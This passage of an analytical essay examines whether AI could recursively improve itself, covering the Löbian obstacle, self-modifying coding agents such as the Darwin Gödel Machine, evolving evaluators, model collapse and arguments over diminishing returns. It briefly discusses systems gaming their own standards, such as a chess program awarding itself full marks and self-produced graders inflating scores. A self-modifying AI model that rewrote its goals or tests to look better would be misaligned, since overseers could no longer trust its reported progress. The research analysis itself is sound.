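The agent knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves "b achieves the goal". To conclude that b achieves the goal, the agent needs the statement "if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal" for every b that the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only for actions that T can already prove will achieve the goal. The agent would therefore have to vet each action itself, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor. Researchers call this problem the Löbian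 obstacle, and it also affects an agent that wants to rewrite its own reasoning.

The agent could give its successor a weaker system. If we add to T an axiom that T's proofs are reliable, an agent using the stronger system can trust a successor that uses T. But each successor then has to reason in a weaker system than its maker did. An agent that started with 20 such axioms, each stating that the system below is reliable, could build a chain of at most 20 successors.

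*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. Its maker can then decide about each of its judgements as it comes up, instead of endorsing them all in advance. This could work well if the successor hands over its proofs, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A machine that rewrites itself, however, would have to put the code that does the checking off limits. It could never improve that code, which might then slow everything down. The paper also offers a more technical solution, which replaces provability with a weaker notion of what an agent may assert.

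Another approach is to change the logic of belief. Step 2 of the derivation assumes that whenever T proves something, T also proves that it has done so. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that don't always know whether they know something, so Löb's theorem no longer follows. This removes the obstacle, but the agent still needs a reason to think that its successor reasons well.

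People usually trust a colleague based on the colleague's record, without a proof, and allow for mistakes. An AI system could trust itself in the same way. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a reasoner that makes estimates and revises them when it meets new arguments. Such a reasoner could raise its estimate for a claim after learning that a good argument for it exists, even before seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this kind of self-trust.

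Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, observed in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, try to turn this observation into positive results. They count an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. One of their theorems concerns an agent that chooses at the start a policy for what it will do in every situation. If only the agent's outward behaviour affects how well it does, then for any policy that includes self-modification, some policy without it does at least as well, so the agent never has a reason to prefer changing itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything and leaves no later decision to trust.

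They also consider an agent that makes each decision when it comes up, and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button, loses its memory of doing so, and then has to choose again. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and end up with $5 instead of $10. An agent with this problem would have good reason to rewrite itself. The theorem for such agents has to assume that the problem never arises, and they admit that the agent's self-trust then depends on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

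Both theorems are about an agent that has no reason to change, so we can conclude little from them about one that becomes cleverer. Trust based on probabilities also lacks the guarantee that proof was supposed to provide. Suppose an agent is 99.9% confident in each of its successor's decisions, and mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of no mistakes is only about 37%. This may be acceptable if the mistakes are small and correctable, but not if a single one would be disastrous.

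The Löbian obstacle matters most to anyone who wants to be certain that a line of successors will keep to its original goal. People and machines can still build successors without that certainty, which is how engineers have always worked.

### Whether a closed program can gain anything

Some people compare self-improvement to pulling oneself up by one's own bootstraps. They argue that a program that receives nothing from outside can never contain more than its programmer put into it. One can state this exactly with Kolmogorov complexity, K, the shortest-program length that Legg and Hutter used to weight environments.

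Suppose a deterministic program p rewrites itself over and over without any input, and xₜ is the result after t rounds. Then

K(xₜ) ≤ |p| + log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t + c

where |p| is the length of p and c is a constant that does not depend on t. The reason is simple. To reproduce xₜ, one needs only the original program and the number of rounds. Writing down t takes about log₂ t bits, and the next term allows for marking where the number ends. For a billion rounds, these two terms come to about 40 bits. A program of a million bits could therefore rewrite itself a billion times and hardly increase in complexity.

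The bound is correct, but complexity in this sense has little to do with competence. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of nearly a million bits, yet they are useless. A program that plays perfect chess can be very short, since it only has to work through every possible continuation and choose the best move, but it would take far too long to be useful. A practical chess program has to find good moves quickly, and K does not measure speed.

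The go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much a system can gain from computation alone. In 2017 it started with the rules of go and random moves, trained only by playing against itself, and became stronger than the earlier AlphaGo, which had learned from human games. Its network had millions of parameters. But if its random numbers had come from a deterministic generator, the training program, the generator's starting value and the number of steps would have been enough to reproduce the network. It would have gained almost nothing as measured by K, even though it went from random to superhuman play.

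Most real AI systems are not closed, because they take in text, pictures, experimental results and user reactions. A computer with an ordinary internet connection can receive a million bits in less than a second.

The objection is partly right about facts that have to be observed. A closed program could keep proving theorems forever, but it couldn't find out which of two drugs lowers blood pressure more unless its original data already determined the answer.

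### Classes of computing machine

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, argued in his commentary that the theory of computation refutes Chalmers's argument. He distinguished ordinary computers (level M2) from hypothetical machines (level M3) that could solve problems no ordinary computer can, such as determining whether any given program will ever stop. No machine at level M2 can create one at level M3, so Bringsjord concluded that a chain starting from ordinary AI could never reach AI++. He also argued that humans are at level M3 and AI is confined to M2, in which case AI could not even match us.

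Chalmers answers that a machine's level does not determine how intelligent it is. If human brains are at level M2, then so are the brains of mice and apes, and Einstein's was too. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of this level, so there may be plenty of room within it for AI+ and AI++. This reply seems decisive. A home computer from 1985 and a modern data centre are at the same level if we ignore their memory limits, but only the data centre can run a large language model.

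Chalmers adds that an M2 machine might be able to build an M3 machine after all, if physics allows M3 machines to exist. The theory of computation limits what a program can create from its own resources and digital input, but a program that controlled a laboratory could use physical processes that no program can reproduce.

Chalmers sees little reason to place humans at level M3. Bringsjord has elsewhere relied on arguments from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that people can see the truth of certain statements that a given formal system can't prove. Chalmers thinks these arguments fail. The usual reply is that we can see the truth of these statements only if we know that the system is consistent, and often we don't. Even if our brains did go beyond computation, engineers might use the same process in a machine, which is also the answer to Pigliucci's doubts about algorithms.

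An ordinary program can also make progress on an M3 problem if it is allowed to revise its answers. It can guess that another program will never stop, run that program, and correct the guess if it does stop. The guess is eventually right in every case. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* sets out which problems this kind of revision can solve, and shows that no program can determine in general when the last correction has been made. A machine at level M2 could therefore reach the right answers without being able to tell that it had finished.

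### When the standard of improvement changes

Moser's gate has a fixed score, and a Gödel machine begins with a definite utility function. But a system that could rewrite any part of itself could also rewrite its standard of improvement. The chess program described by Everitt and colleagues could give every outcome the maximum score. It would then be perfect by its new standard but win fewer games, so a higher score by a system's own standard does not show that a later version is better.

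Perrier thinks this problem is fundamental. He calls whatever a modification leaves fixed its "supplement", a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. In von Neumann's automaton, for example, the supplement is the tape, which the automaton doesn't rewrite while building from it. In Perrier's algebra, self-modification is *strong* if it disturbs every component that the system distinguishes within itself. He expects a superintelligence to be able to do this, since it could change anything about itself, including how it judges and describes itself. Doing so would leave it with no fixed standard.

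This conclusion doesn't follow from his definitions. Suppose a system has four components, two aims and two skills, and an update swaps the aims with each other and the skills with each other, turning (1, 2, 3, 4) into (2, 1, 4, 3). Every component has changed, so this is strong self-modification, but the division between aims and skills survives. If we keep the aims and set the skills to 0, we get (2, 1, 0, 0) whether we do so before or after the update. If the system describes itself simply by labelling its four components, this division passes Perrier's test for an identity that all the system's operations preserve.

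A system that can change every component also doesn't have to change them all at once. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, replacing each plank while standing on the others. A system could likewise revise one of its standards while relying on the rest, and revise those later.

Perrier compares strong self-modification to the liar paradox, the sentence "this sentence is false". His evidence is that the system's description of its updated self differs from the result of applying the update to its old description. But the same kind of difference arises, without paradox, when a diary entry goes out of date. If someone writes that her desk is untidy and then tidies it, tidying the page won't correct the entry. She has to look at the desk again and write a new one. The liar sentence is paradoxical because it can't consistently be either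 true or false, and Perrier derives no such contradiction for self-modifying systems. In his algebra, the paradox arises when the order of two operations doesn't matter, while strong self-modification requires a case in which it does, and he never shows that one leads to the other.

A question remains once we set the paradox aside. Suppose an AI mathematician judges itself by how many theorems it proves, and then decides that helping people understand mathematics is more important.

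| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems proved each day | 100 | 60 |
| Proofs that mathematicians find illuminating | 5 | 20 |

A system that changes its own standard can get worse by the old standard and better by the new one. If we judge it only by the old standard, we can correctly condemn a chess program that awards itself full marks. But then no system could ever improve its standards, and people seem to do this all the time. A scientist who learns to distrust small samples, for example, has better standards than before.

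Perhaps a new standard is better if the old one, properly applied, supports it. The scientist already wanted true conclusions, and she adopts a stricter test because she sees that the old one often misled her. The chess program fails this requirement, because its goal of winning games gives it no reason to abandon that goal. However, even if each version approves only a slight change to its standards, the hundredth version could have standards that the first would have found appalling.

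Chalmers can avoid this difficulty because H, in his general argument, is an ability that *we* care about. We could keep measuring how well the machines cure diseases or prove theorems, whatever the machines came to value. A changing standard therefore doesn't make an intelligence explosion incoherent, but it could interrupt one if the system alone decides which changes to keep. A system that came to prefer elegant code, or whatever made its own tests easiest to pass, would select its successors for that, and we would have no particular reason to expect them to be better at designing machines.

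## What programs that rewrite their own code have achieved

The experimental programs that come closest to Yudkowsky's seed AI are coding agents that edit the software around their own language models but leave the models' weights unchanged. People, rather than the programs, supply the benchmark that measures whether each edit helped.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the original Gödel machine's demand for proof and tested each change instead. Their program starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. It then repeats these steps:

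1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request by editing its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the harder benchmark the best agents go on to 200.
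5. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four. An agent that solves only 20% and has no children gets about 0.05, so the program still tries it now and then. This tolerance paid off. The best agent's line of descent included two that had scored below their own parents.

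After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, which has tasks in six programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ordinary good engineering, such as letting the agents view part of a file, replace a single passage without overwriting the rest, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

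Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with one feature removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full program | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

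The program gained 30 points on SWE-bench in the full run, and 19 when the starting agent made all the modifications. The 11-point difference is the best evidence of recursive self-improvement, since it appeared only when improved agents made the later changes. However, the full run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a comparison run cost about $10,000. With the full run's budget, the starting agent could have made roughly twice as many attempts, though its gains had already tapered off.

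The language model inside the agent can matter more than the code around it. On Polyglot, an agent using o3-mini scored 30.7% after 80 rounds of self-modification. The unmodified starting agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the evolved code raised that only to 33.3%. The code evolved on SWE-bench transferred much better, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. All these models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what such a program could reach today.

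### The successors of 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that a good coder will have good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch between an agent's score and its descendants' performance, and proposes judging the agent by its descendants instead. Suppose agent A solves 50 tasks out of 100 and its two children solve 40 each, while agent B solves 40 and its children solve 55 and 60. A has the higher score, but B's family solves 52% of its tasks and A's only 43%, so the Huxley machine would favour B. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), perfect knowledge of this family measure would, under certain assumptions, be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, but a real program has to estimate it from the descendants it has already built.

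In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decides what to modify next, and the agents can't alter it. The design also relies on the fact that editing an agent happens to be a coding task. Getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at editing its code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hyperagent", which combines the code that solves tasks with the code that proposes modifications, and can rewrite both. It did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot. It also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted or rejected AI papers, scoring 71% on new papers, against 63% for a reviewer that people designed.

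All these programs use a fixed evaluation. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a program whose evaluators evolve as well. In each period, one evaluator, such as a code reviewer, grades all the agents' work while rival evaluators compete to match a fixed set of correct answers or human judgements. The best rival then takes over, and the program deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. If the estimates of the evaluators' accuracy are off by at most 2 percentage points, a replacement can be at most 4 points less accurate than its predecessor.

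Iacob and colleagues tested their program with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. They compared it with a version of hyperagents that chooses parents by the Huxley method and keeps its evaluator fixed. Both programs evolved their code with the model at low reasoning effort. The table gives their scores on tasks that were not used during that evolution.

| Agent code | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
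|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standard code | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| Evolved with a fixed evaluator | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| Evolved with evolving evaluators | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The Red Queen machine clearly won, but its lead over the simple code shrank from 13.3 points at low effort to 2.7 at high effort. The model could get much of the evolved code's benefit by reasoning for longer.

Evaluators that evolve are more useful, and riskier, where no test can score the work directly. In one experiment, the Red Queen program wrote proofs for Olympiad problems, and a panel of three automated graders marked them out of 7. Its best prover averaged 4.33, against 4.07 for a system designed by people. But one of the graders came from the Red Queen program. Without that grader, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system averaged 4.08. The human-designed system also wrote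 more proofs that earned full marks.

The programs differ in how much they can change.

| Program | What it modifies | What stays fixed | What supplies the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and other code | Model weights, the choice of parents, the procedure for proposing changes | Coding benchmarks |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Model weights, the search method | Coding benchmarks, pooled over descendants |
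| Hyperagents | The agent's code and memory, and the procedure for proposing changes | Model weights, the tasks, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents | Benchmarks, including past human decisions |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The same as hyperagents, plus the evaluators | Model weights, the software that runs the search and counts scores | Benchmarks, and evaluators checked against fixed answers |

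*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other programs that modify themselves in similar ways. Gödel Agent changes its code while it is running, and Live-SWE-Agent improves its own tools while it works on a problem. The Mendel Gödel Machine is another such program, and the 2026 paper on it cites a biology book by Pigliucci.

How much of this counts as *self*-improvement depends on what one considers part of the system. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* treats the Darwin Gödel Machine's language model and test results as outside resources, so only the agents' code and the archive change. On that view, most of the intelligence in the process comes from something the program can't modify.

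### Whether the ability to improve has itself improved

In a survey of self-improving software, Yampolskiy distinguished three levels. At the first, a program modifies itself but does not necessarily get better, like a computer virus that rewrites its code to avoid detection. In weak recursive self-improvement, a program improves within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. In strong recursive self-improvement, its ability to improve also grows, which could start a feedback loop with no obvious limit. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, who proposed the introspection threshold, place virtually all current systems at the weak level and think no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one.

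The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that a program can get better at improving itself. About 51% of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every modification. This is a modest standard, because an agent can meet it without being better than its parent.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran a more direct test. They took hyperagents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot, and moved them to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part that proposes modifications and measured how much it could raise the grading score in 50 attempts.

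| What they transferred | Median gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Only the part that solves tasks | 10 points |
| Only the part that proposes modifications | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

The hyperagents had therefore learned something about making improvements that was useful beyond the tasks they had evolved on. For instance, they had written code to record how each generation performed and kept notes on what had gone wrong. One hyperagent noted that the latest change had made a reviewer accept 94% of papers, and suggested stricter criteria. People had adapted a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine to the earlier tasks, but its agents gained nothing after the same transfer.

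But the 63 points exaggerate the gain. The starting agent scored zero at grading mathematics because its answers were in the wrong format, so an unknown part of the gain came from fixing the format. When the researchers began with a working grader that people had designed, a transferred hyperagent raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also let the whole program keep modifying itself for 200 rounds. Runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached 64.0%, and runs that began from scratch reached 61.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The inherited skill gave the program a head start, but there is no good evidence that it improved the final result. The researchers accept that they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

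So the hyperagents meet part of Yampolskiy's description of the strong level, because their procedure for making improvements got better. An intelligence explosion would also require the better procedure to produce a still better one, and so on for many rounds, which nobody has shown.

### Self-correction and training on one's own output

Earlier experiments help explain why these programs rely on outside tests. In 2023, a method called Self-Refine had a language model criticise and rewrite its own answers, and the gains stopped after a few rounds. In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that without outside feedback, models could not reliably correct their own reasoning and often did worse after revising it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite both results as signs of a general limit.

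Revision can lower a model's score even if the model is better than chance at spotting its errors. Suppose it gets 80 answers out of 100 right. On review, it changes 10 of the 20 wrong answers and corrects 5 of them. It also changes 8 of the 80 right answers and gets all 8 wrong. Its score falls to 77, even though it changed wrong answers at five times the rate of right ones.

These results come from models that are now obsolete. The reasoning models described earlier seem to benefit from arguing with themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also improved when a model chose among several attempts without seeing the benchmark results. The flat claim that language models can't correct themselves is therefore out of date. But models learn to reason well partly from rewards for correct answers, so some of the outside feedback now comes during training instead of during use. And Zhang, Yuan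 and Zhang cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models' reflections sometimes reinforced their mistakes.

Automated judges can also favour machine-written work. Iacob and colleagues found that a reviewer evolved against a fixed standard accepted AI-generated papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. The researchers had to notice this bias and decide it was a fault before they could correct it, which they did by rewarding later reviewers for rejecting AI papers that an earlier one had accepted. The new reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions.

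Model collapse is another danger for a system that retrained its own model. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described how models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety with each generation. For example, if 1% of a model's output mentions some rare disease and the next model trains on 100 samples of that output, there is a 37% chance that none of the samples mentions the disease. The next model then won't learn about the disease, so its output won't mention it either. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer facts. Dohmatob and colleagues reported the same year that even a small share of model-generated data could stop larger training sets from producing better models.

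Model collapse can't affect the Darwin Gödel Machine or its successors, because they never retrain their models. Systems that do retrain can also avoid it. AlphaGo Zero did, because the rules of go determined the winner of each game it played against itself. The danger is greatest when a system trains on unchecked output.

### The claimed introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suspect that a deeper reason self-improvement stalls is that present models fall short of their conjectured threshold. To pass it, a system would have to model itself, use that model to predict its behaviour, compare the predictions with what happens, and change itself accordingly. They argue that present language models do only fragments of this, which they call "quasi-introspection".

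Experiments on whether models can introspect have had mixed results. In a 2025 study by Binder and colleagues, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first had some private access to itself. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models about their own grammatical judgements. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to have a certain attitude to risk could describe that attitude accurately. "Quasi-introspection" is a fair name for this ability, since a system that can report some of its tendencies may still have very little access to how its weights produce them.

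On DeepSWE, the program with a fixed evaluator stopped finding better coders, while the Red Queen machine went on improving. Both used GPT-6 Astra, so the model's knowledge of itself was the same in each. The quality of the evaluation, rather than poor introspection, therefore seems to have caused that stall. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also say that model collapse would harm even a system with a perfect model of itself, so not every obstacle to self-improvement comes from a lack of introspection.

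A more general reply is that a system can improve by trial and error without understanding itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compare their method to biological evolution, in which mutations occur without being checked in advance and the ones that work persist. Human brains evolved through this process.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang could answer that their framework already allows for this. In their formal model, a system runs a modified copy of itself for a limited time and keeps the change if the copy does better. They mention genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution, as one way to choose the changes. But the Darwin Gödel Machine also runs and scores modified copies of itself, so if that counts as introspection, it can already introspect on its own code. If introspection also requires understanding why a change works, evolution is a counterexample.

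A program can find improvements more cheaply if it understands the code it is changing. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. If one proposal in five is an improvement, finding one costs about $1,750 on average. If the program made random edits and only one in a million helped, it would cost $350 million. The Darwin Gödel Machine can afford trial and error because a capable model reads the failures and suggests sensible changes to code it can understand. Model weights are much harder to understand, and testing a new way of training them can mean training a whole model, so a system trying to improve its weights could afford far fewer bad guesses.

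## Whether each improvement is large enough to produce the next

Each improvement may be smaller than the last, even if a system can find improvements to itself and has the resources to test them. Good's reasoning shows at most that every machine in the chain could design a better one. If the gains shrink fast enough, even an endless chain of better machines never gets far beyond the first.

Chalmers uses the proportionality thesis to rule out percentage gains that shrink from one generation to the next. If people have an intelligence of 1 and the best machine they can build has 1.1, the thesis implies that the machine can build one with at least 1.21. If the machine could reach only 1.155, its best design would be just 5% better than people's best, and the thesis would be false.

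### Constant and shrinking gains

Here are three chains of machines that all begin with a gain of 10%. The second is Chalmers' own example of diminishing returns.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5%…) | The nth gain is 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%…) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
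| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 | 1.55 |

The first chain reaches a hundredfold increase in 49 generations, but the second levels off at about 1.21. The third shows that a chain with shrinking gains doesn't always level off. It would eventually pass any level, but its growth is too slow to call an explosion, since doubling would take about 620 generations and a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10¹⁹.

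Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only a limited number of generations, such as 100. An average gain of 4.7% per generation would then increase intelligence about a hundredfold. Almost everyone accepts that the gains will shrink at some point, so an opponent has to argue that they will shrink too soon to produce such an increase. Chalmers adds that even if they do, a modest increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

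### McDermott's objection and the minimum step

The AI researcher Drew McDermott thought the argument failed for purely mathematical reasons. In *Response to The Singularity by David Chalmers* (2012), he pointed out that a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Chalmers answered that McDermott had overlooked the minimum step, δ. By definition, each system in the chain exceeds its maker by at least as much as the first AI+ system exceeded its own maker.

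This answer keeps the argument valid but gives no reason to believe its premise. In the second chain above, the first machine exceeds its makers by 10%, so δ is 10%. The best machine it can build exceeds it by only 5%, so by definition that machine isn't the next member. Chalmers' chain stops there, although the machines go on getting slightly better, so his premise that every member can create another is false in this case. He recognizes that a critic can question this premise, and says only that McDermott's formal point gives no grounds for doing so. The minimum step would beg the question if Chalmers offered it as evidence that gains stay large, but he relies on the proportionality thesis for that. McDermott could restate his objection as a doubt about the thesis.

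McDermott also argued that no method of improving AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that he uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to think of new methods. Suppose each method first yields a 10% gain, the gain halves with each generation, and systems find a new method every five generations. Each batch of five generations then multiplies intelligence by about 1.21, and 25 batches multiply it more than a hundredfold. Diminishing returns within each method are therefore compatible with steady growth overall, provided that systems keep finding new methods as good as the old ones.

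McDermott also gave a more technical version of the objection. He defined an extendible method so that each improved program must solve ever larger cases of certain very hard problems, such as timetabling, in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their size. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no program can do this for every case. Muehlhauser (2012) replied that an intelligence explosion requires only that a program come to vastly outperform humans. That seems right, since nobody thinks people can solve every large timetabling problem quickly.

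### What is wrong with the teaching explosion

Chalmers suggests checking whether the argument about AI shares the flaws of the "superteacher" argument, in which better teachers train still better teachers without end.

Teachers have trained other teachers for thousands of years without causing an intelligence explosion. This is partly because every pupil begins as a baby with much the same kind of brain, which a teacher can't replace with a better one, and partly because a pupil takes about twenty years to become a teacher. These problems limit AI designers less, because they can change the architecture of the system they are building, start from an existing system's code and weights, and copy the result in minutes.

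The third flaw is that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better. Suppose a pupil's eventual skill is 50 points plus half the teacher's skill. An ordinary teacher with a skill of 100 then produces pupils with a skill of 100. A superteacher with 110 produces pupils with 105, who produce pupils with 102.5, and the advantage gradually disappears. AI design could have this flaw too, if the quality of a new system depended heavily on data and computing power that its designer could not improve. But a designer's discoveries normally remain in the code for the next designer to use, so an advantage is less likely to vanish completely, which makes an explosion more plausible for software than for teaching.

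### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in the most detail that gains would not stay large. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the assumption that their intelligence would then grow very fast for a long time.

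He begins by arguing that singularity theorists bear a heavy burden of proof. He considers their claim extraordinary, and so in need of extraordinary evidence, because even exponential growth is often too slow to produce a singularity. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Princeton CITP similarly observes that a savings account that pays 1% grows exponentially without making its owner unimaginably rich. Many singularity theorists therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity on a definite date. In one such model, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

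Curves of this kind have led to wrong predictions before. A 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

In his 2022 working paper, Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible", but in the published version, which has the same title, he calls them "undersupported". The weaker word fits his arguments better, since most of them are reasons to expect slower growth, and he accepts that they don't make an explosion physically impossible. Yet he still writes in the published version that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial, which is a stronger claim than saying the hypothesis lacks support.

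His target is also more ambitious than Chalmers' conclusion. Chalmers allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, and intelligence in his chain grows by a constant percentage each generation. Whether that is fast enough depends on how long a generation lasts. The 49 generations would take nearly a century at two years each, but about four years at one month each.

### Ideas that become harder to find

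Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. People catch the easy fish first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

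His example closest to AI is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, but the doublings continued because companies put far more money and people into the research. So progress can be exponential even as ideas become harder to find, as long as research effort grows quickly enough to compensate.

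Thorstad expects that companies can't keep increasing their effort like this. In an intelligence explosion, however, AI systems would supply much of the additional effort themselves. He answers that fishing-out is a feature of problems, so it would slow artificial researchers just as it slows human ones. That is true, but progress would still speed up if effort grew faster than productivity fell, and the dispute is about whether it would. For example, if research became half as productive while effective research effort tripled, progress would speed up by half.

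### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A process with several parts can't go faster than its slowest part allows. If an AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work of making its successor and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Speeding up the nine-tenths tenfold makes the whole 5.3 times as fast, and a hundredfold speedup makes it 9.2 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Thorstad expects such bottlenecks in mining, power generation and the construction of chip factories, which nobody is likely to make thousands of times more efficient overnight.

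He concludes that a single bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion, but his argument supports only the claim that it would slow one down. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a tenfold speed-up would still produce a decade of progress every year. The bottleneck also may not be permanent, because a later system might automate the remaining tenth.

Physical limits are a firmer barrier. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and these chips use so much energy that overheating is a problem. Thorstad says many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, if it hasn't already. But Chalmers thinks foreseeable energy supplies would be enough for many generations of AI+. They disagree about how high the limit is, and Ord shows that there may be several. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about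 the world. Far below that level, progress could stop at the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, or whatever a system can learn from the available data. An explosion that began with one kind of AI might therefore end at a lower level than one that began with another.

Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources developers put into it. He cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. The chess and go results depend on the choice of units, since both use the logarithmic Elo scale. The general pattern is still a problem for anyone who expects faster hardware alone to cause an explosion. If each equal step in performance takes ten times as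 much computing as the last, each generation has to make computing ten times cheaper or more efficient to keep the same pace.

But this argument is about what developers gain from more hardware, while the proportionality thesis is about what they gain from more intelligent designers. A more intelligent designer might achieve the same performance with much less computing power.

### The evidence from Turing and from Moore's law

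Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one historical comparison. He calls the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person relatively small, yet Turing helped create the computer, while an average person would have created nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. A large gain then doesn't show that gains would stay large through dozens of later rounds of improvement.

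He also notes that Chalmers shifts from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. If we consider only design ability, it isn't obvious that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, or that his machines could design anything. These objections seem decisive against the example. Chalmers' general claim that a 10% gain would lead to all sorts of breakthroughs could still be true, but he gives no other evidence for it here.

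Bostrom's argument has more parts. He defines *optimization power* as the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for its quality, and *recalcitrance* as how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. Then

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Suppose optimization power is proportional to the system's intelligence, I, because the system does the work itself. What happens next depends on recalcitrance.

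| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement is proportional to | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | I² | Hyperbolic, reaching infinity in a finite time |
| Stays constant | I | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to I | 1 | A straight line |

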